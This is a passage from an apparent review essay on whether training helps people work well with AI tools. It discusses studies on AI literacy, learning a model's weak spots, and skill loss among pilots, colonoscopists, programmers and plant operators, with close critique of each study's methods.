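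The "thought partner" group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the other group 17.3, not a significant difference. About two-thirds of all documents got full marks, so the grading left little room to detect a difference. Farach and colleagues then compared the share of perfect scores, a measure they had not planned to use, and found 77% in the "thought partner" group and 62% in the other.

That comparison leaves out people who submitted nothing. Only 87 of 194 employees in the "thought partner" group handed in a document, compared with 123 of 194 in the other group. In total, the "thought partner" group produced 67 perfect documents and the other group produced 76. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer the new framing to ordinary training.

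### Literacy that researchers measured but did not teach

In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. They gave a randomly chosen group ChatGPT Pro accounts and had the rest work without the internet, as in their examinations. All the apprentices did the same first task, then one task from their curriculum and two that went beyond it.

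ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, depending on the task, and by 26 to 31 points on the tasks beyond the curriculum. Immediately after finishing each task, apprentices also answered four questions about it without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT understood the material no worse than those who had not, and better on several tasks.

The gains were generally larger among apprentices whose self-reported AI literacy was above the median. This pattern came mainly from how they rated themselves on using AI effectively, rather than on understanding how it works. It does not establish that schools should teach AI literacy with an emphasis on practical use.

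Literacy may affect how much apprentices gain from ChatGPT, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. Brosch and colleagues randomly assigned ChatGPT, so the gain within each half of the apprentices is an effect of having it. They didn't randomly assign literacy, however, and the more literate half might, for example, also be better programmers, more interested in computers or more confident.

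Suppose that half of the apprentices are enthusiasts who gain 40 points from ChatGPT, and that the other half gain 25. Suppose also that 80% of the enthusiasts rate their AI literacy above the median, while only 20% of the others do. The average gains would then be

above the median: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 37 points

below the median: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 25 = 28 points

In this example, the more literate half gains 9 points more, even though literacy has no effect on the gain. A course that taught everyone to score highly on the questionnaire would therefore not change anyone's gain.

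Brosch and colleagues found that the gains did not vary systematically with the apprentices' earlier education, which makes schooling a less likely explanation, but they did not randomise interest or ability. They cite an experiment by Mehmood and colleagues (2026) that found targeted training in an AI tool increased both its use and its effect on productivity. Such evidence can support a course because the researchers changed the training itself.

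### Learning a model's weaknesses from examples

A course can also teach people where a particular model fails. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with 150 online workers, who could answer each question about a short passage of text themselves or leave it to an AI. The researchers had made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

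One group of 50 workers first answered nine example questions, chosen by an algorithm to cover different strengths and weaknesses of the AI. After answering, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two similar questions that showed where the lesson stopped applying, and wrote down a rule for when to rely on the AI.

Only 25 of the 50 workers wrote the right rules, such as that the AI was good at questions about musicians. Others drew lessons that were too broad, like one who decided it was "good at people". Workers with the right rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test for how well their answers matched the correct ones, while the rest scored 53.5. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one between apprentices, since workers who found the right rules may have been better at the questions anyway.

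Overall, the taught group scored 58.2 and an untaught group scored 57.6. The untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

In a later experiment, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues told people the pattern instead of leaving them to find it (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023). The researchers used records of earlier users to find groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words, such as clear motorways at night. Trainees practised on an example from each group, got feedback, read the description and repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

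The first task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% |
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with AI, after a simpler set of examples | 80.4% |
| People with AI, after the full lessons | 82.6% |

Everyone working with the AI had seen a summary of its overall accuracy, so the rise from 77.2% to 82.6% is evidence that the lessons helped beyond that summary. The evidence that the descriptions helped is weaker, because the simpler examples without them worked almost as well. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of lesson runs from about −1.5 to 5.9 points.

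In the second task, people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. The lessons had no effect on their scores, which were 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They first asked whether the model's mistakes formed patterns worth teaching, and used two measures for any group of questions:

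coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Sixty of the 1,000 questions are about linear equations, and the model gets 24 of those wrong and 36 right. The coverage is 24% (24 of the 100 errors) and the error ratio is 0.67 (24 wrong answers divided by 36 right ones). A user who never asks the model about linear equations avoids 24 errors but also gives up 36 right answers.

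On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups of problems with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such group, which covered 11.2%. Someone who learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly would still be unprepared for the other 88.8% of its errors. Short lists of topics to avoid may become less useful as models improve.

There were patterns to teach, at least for GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues found that the 2023 method often described them poorly, and suspect this is one reason the lessons failed. They also questioned the test, because a user who knows that the AI is bad at a question may still have no better answer of her own, so knowing this does not raise her score.

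In one study, 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, both before and after lessons on its weaknesses. Eighteen of them became better at predicting its failures. But they saw the same questions twice, and the study had no comparison group without lessons, so practice may explain part of the improvement. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions from the lessons that did not fit.

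Measuring how well people predict failures is the right way to find out whether they learned the lesson. An employer also needs the joint score, because a user who recognises a bad answer but can't replace it needs somebody else to ask.

### What confidence ratings cannot establish

*Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop for medical residents at the Mayo Clinic. Residents asked an AI tool of their choice about a fictional patient and compared the answers in small groups. They then learned to check answers in three steps: rephrasing the question and asking the model about its uncertainty, comparing its claims with guidelines or published research, and considering whether the advice suits the particular patient.

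The share of respondents who were confident that they could critically appraise AI output rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% afterwards. The share who worried about inaccurate predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%. Stephenson and colleagues wanted residents to be both more confident and more wary. They present these results only as a description of the groups.

Even the rise in confidence is uncertain. The surveys were anonymous, with 53 responses before the workshop and 44 after it. If the same people answered both, except for nine who skipped the second because they still felt unsure, counting those nine would lower the second confidence figure from 79.5% to 66%, less than six points above the first.

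Nobody tested whether residents could find a mistake or would use the three steps on a busy ward, which is a larger problem than the response rate. Residents also took the survey immediately after the workshop, so it could not measure what they remembered a month later.

A test with planted errors would fit the existing timetable. A different thirteenth of the residents came to the clinic each month, so those still waiting for the workshop could have been given the same test as those who had just taken it. The errors would need regular updating. Stephenson and colleagues noticed that OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, seemed to give more consistent answers over the months, which made it harder to find cases that showed its limits.

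### New tasks and new models

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lessons about AI carried over to a different subject. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, how to write prompts and how to judge answers. They practised on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, as did pupils who had not attended.

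Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out important information, but the pupils did not know this.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

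Pupils from the workshop behaved differently on a subject they had not practised and judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their ability to tell vague prompts from good ones, measured as d', was 0.53 compared with 0.28, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Their questionnaire answers about AI barely correlated with their scores (0.01), which is another reason not to judge a course by self-ratings.

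The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The results also conflict with an earlier study cited by Clerc and colleagues. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short AI literacy course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Both results may be right, because a pupil can learn to improve a vague request without learning to reject a false answer.

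Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment included a smaller test of transfer. Workers practised on nine examples, which covered nine of the AI's eleven topics, and were later tested on all eleven. When they left a question to the AI, they scored about 8 points higher on the practised topics than on the other two. The difference was not statistically significant because there were so few questions on the unpractised topics.

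Of the studies described here, only these two clearly measured whether skill with AI transferred beyond what the training covered. Wiles and colleagues tested what consultants could do without ChatGPT, but that test measured their knowledge of data science. None of the studies was designed to teach people with one model and test them with another.

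## How skills fade when automation does the work, and how they are kept up

A course can teach a developer where a coding agent tends to fail, but she still has to read code well enough to find and fix the agent's mistakes. As Bainbridge warned, automation takes away much of the practice that maintains these skills, even though operators need them to notice a failure and take over.

Losing a skill is different from never acquiring it. A pilot who navigated by radio beacons for ten years and then let a computer do it for twenty may have lost the skill. A programmer who has used a coding agent since her first day at work may never have learned to do the agent's work herself, just as the BCG consultants did not learn data science by doing it with ChatGPT. A short refresher might be enough for the pilot, but the programmer needs the original training. To show that someone lost a skill, researchers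 have to know how well that person once did, and to show that someone never learned it, they need a comparison with similar learners who practised without automation.

### Pilots who can still steer but lose their place

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at the thinking that goes with flying, such as recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

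Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator to see whether the same pattern appears. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on and in 7 of 48 with both aids off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble in the half-automated condition, where they steered by the flight director while the automatic throttle controlled engine power. After abandoning a landing, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in this condition,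 compared with 2 of 32 with the aids off. Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves without the autopilot.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing by radio beacon, without the flight computer and its map. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it.

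| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed everything without an error. Nearly all of them could still operate the beacon equipment. The pilots made errors because they did not consistently check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

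The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. The experimenters made instruments fail after secretly switching off the system that announces such failures. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 looked at another altimeter, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

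The experiment can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them on the same tasks earlier in their careers. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. The 1971 study, which tested the same people before and after, makes it likely that these pilots had lost some navigation skill.

Pilots might keep up their navigation skills by following along while the computer navigates. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often tended to make more navigation errors (correlation 0.56, 95% interval about 0.09 to 0.83). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots have stopped following the computer's work and so get less mental practice. But people who are easily distracted would probably make more errors even if they had lost no skill.

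### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it only on some dates, so the same 19 doctors continued to do many examinations without it.

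*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

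Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall, but other things changed at the clinics too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that this extra work could have caused the decline. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between patients. They also note that detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which may be partly regression to the mean.

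The results of examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. AI has raised detection in many trials, so if the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, it should have made up for at least part of the loss and perhaps raised detection above the old level. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI. But so would a general drop in attention, which using AI could cause, so these results don't rule out an effect of AI.

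Lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. If AI was responsible, it probably made them less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may be less motivated and focused without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a "signal", its label for findings from single studies or from designs that leave other explanations open.

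A later trial in Norway found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

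| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but there was no clear sign that they had learned from it or become dependent on it.

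The two studies could both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm might disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. But the Norwegian data are also consistent with a fall of about 5 percentage points among the experienced doctors. The less experienced ones gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period. Neither study had a group of doctors who never used AI, so neither can separate the effect of AI from that of time.

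### Learning with help that is always right

People who are still learning have less skill to lose, but they may learn less when AI helps them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tested 124 people on logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. They first worked without AI. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object, for a small deduction in points. Everyone then worked without AI again. The AI was always right, so the experiment did not test whether people learned to catch its mistakes.

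Each person's "solo share" was the fraction of time on a puzzle spent working before first asking for help. People with a higher solo share improved more. For an otherwise average person, one extra minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. The number of requests did not predict improvement. Someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks for three positions makes more requests than someone who immediately asks for one, but does more of the reasoning.

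The claim that solo share matters more than the number of requests is less certain. The 95% interval for solo share barely excludes zero (0.002 to 0.246) and overlaps heavily with the interval for requests (−0.122 to 0.124). People also chose when to ask, and those who like puzzles may both persist longer and learn faster.

The researchers randomised the price of AI help. People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if easy help hinders learning, but a gap as large as that between no help and cheap help would arise by chance about one time in five.

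Managers who judge trainees by their AI-aided work can overestimate their skill. When the researchers in the experiment predicted people's final performance from their performance in the middle phase, they overestimated those who had used the AI and underestimated those who hadn't.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a clearer effect among people learning something useful. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

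The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The true difference could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some of them spent a long time writing to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. This is a concern for employers because debugging is the skill a developer most needs to check an agent's work.

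Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the AI | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
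| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Having the AI write everything saved only a few minutes. Developers who repeatedly asked it to fix the code were the slowest and learned the least.

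The two developers with the highest scores let the AI write the code and studied it afterwards, so they would have had a low solo share in the puzzle experiment. Two people are far too few to justify recommending their method, but their scores suggest that effort after getting an answer can also produce learning. All six groups are small, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better at learning new libraries anyway. To find out whether teaching these approaches works, a trial would have to assign them at random.

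How much people already know may also matter. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (October 2026) reports a randomised trial with patent attorneys. Senior lawyers who had used AI for 90 days showed better judgement than seniors who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain, but their scores varied more, with more strong results and more weak ones. Perhaps seniors got extra practice at judging by comparing each AI draft with what they knew, while only some juniors worked out why a draft was good or bad.

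### Refresher training in a simulated plant

Chemical plants have had this problem for decades, because operators may go months without starting up a plant by hand. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three experiments, each with 80 engineering students, on a simulated plant that treats waste water. The students spent two hours learning to start it up. A week later, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant again without help.

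For their refresher, some students practised the start-up four times with the manual, and others did it once from memory, as a test. A third group did exercises without operating the plant, such as putting the steps in order. The table gives the students' mistakes in the third week as a share of all possible mistakes.

| Start-up procedure | Practice | Test | Exercises | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
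| Fixed order of steps | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Steps that depend on conditions | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Students who practised made the fewest mistakes in all three experiments. For the fixed procedure, they made 20% of the possible mistakes after the original training and 26% two weeks later. Students without a refresher went from 11% to 53%. Part of this rise comes from the scoring, because Frank and Kluge used each student's best of four attempts after training but only the first attempt in the third week. This difference does not affect the comparison between groups in the third week.

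Practice did not fully preserve the skill. In the experiment with steps that depended on conditions, the practice group's output of purified gas fell from 378 litres to 106, and the refreshers taken together did not significantly reduce mistakes compared with no refresher. It is also unclear whether practice itself is better than testing, because the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once.

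A plant manager can't adopt the one-week interval on the basis of these results, because the students were beginners with two hours of training. An operator with ten years of experience would probably forget more slowly. The students also practiced a procedure they already knew, so the experiments don't show whether half an hour of practice would help anyone diagnose a fault they had never seen.

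### Practising without the automation

For airline pilots, the evidence on scheduled manual practice is less encouraging. In Casner's experiment, pilots who said they practised hand-flying did not fly significantly more accurately than those who didn't. Seven pilots said their airlines at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failed instruments no better than the others. These comparisons used 16 pilots' own accounts of their practice, so they could easily miss a real benefit. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines have pilots practise only a few familiar failures, a weakness that varied practice is meant to correct.

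Casner and colleagues recommend some extra practice at flying without the flight director, because following its commands probably does little to maintain the skill of scanning the instruments. They put more emphasis on practising navigation and diagnosis, which fade faster. Pilots could do this on an ordinary computer, much more cheaply than in a full simulator. Another option is to have pilots follow the automation's work more actively, though Casner and colleagues doubt how well people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

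Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of refreshers with AI tools. Budzyń and colleagues leave ways of preventing skill loss to future research. The Polish clinics come closest to a natural test of scheduled practice. Their doctors worked without AI on many days, but their detection without it still fell. If AI did cause that fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

A software company could test this by randomly assigning some developers to fix bugs without AI for one afternoon a week. After six months, it could give all its developers the same two tests, one on debugging without AI and one on finding errors planted in AI-written code. Some developers might refuse, as many did when METR asked them to do half their tasks without AI, although one afternoon a week is a much smaller request.
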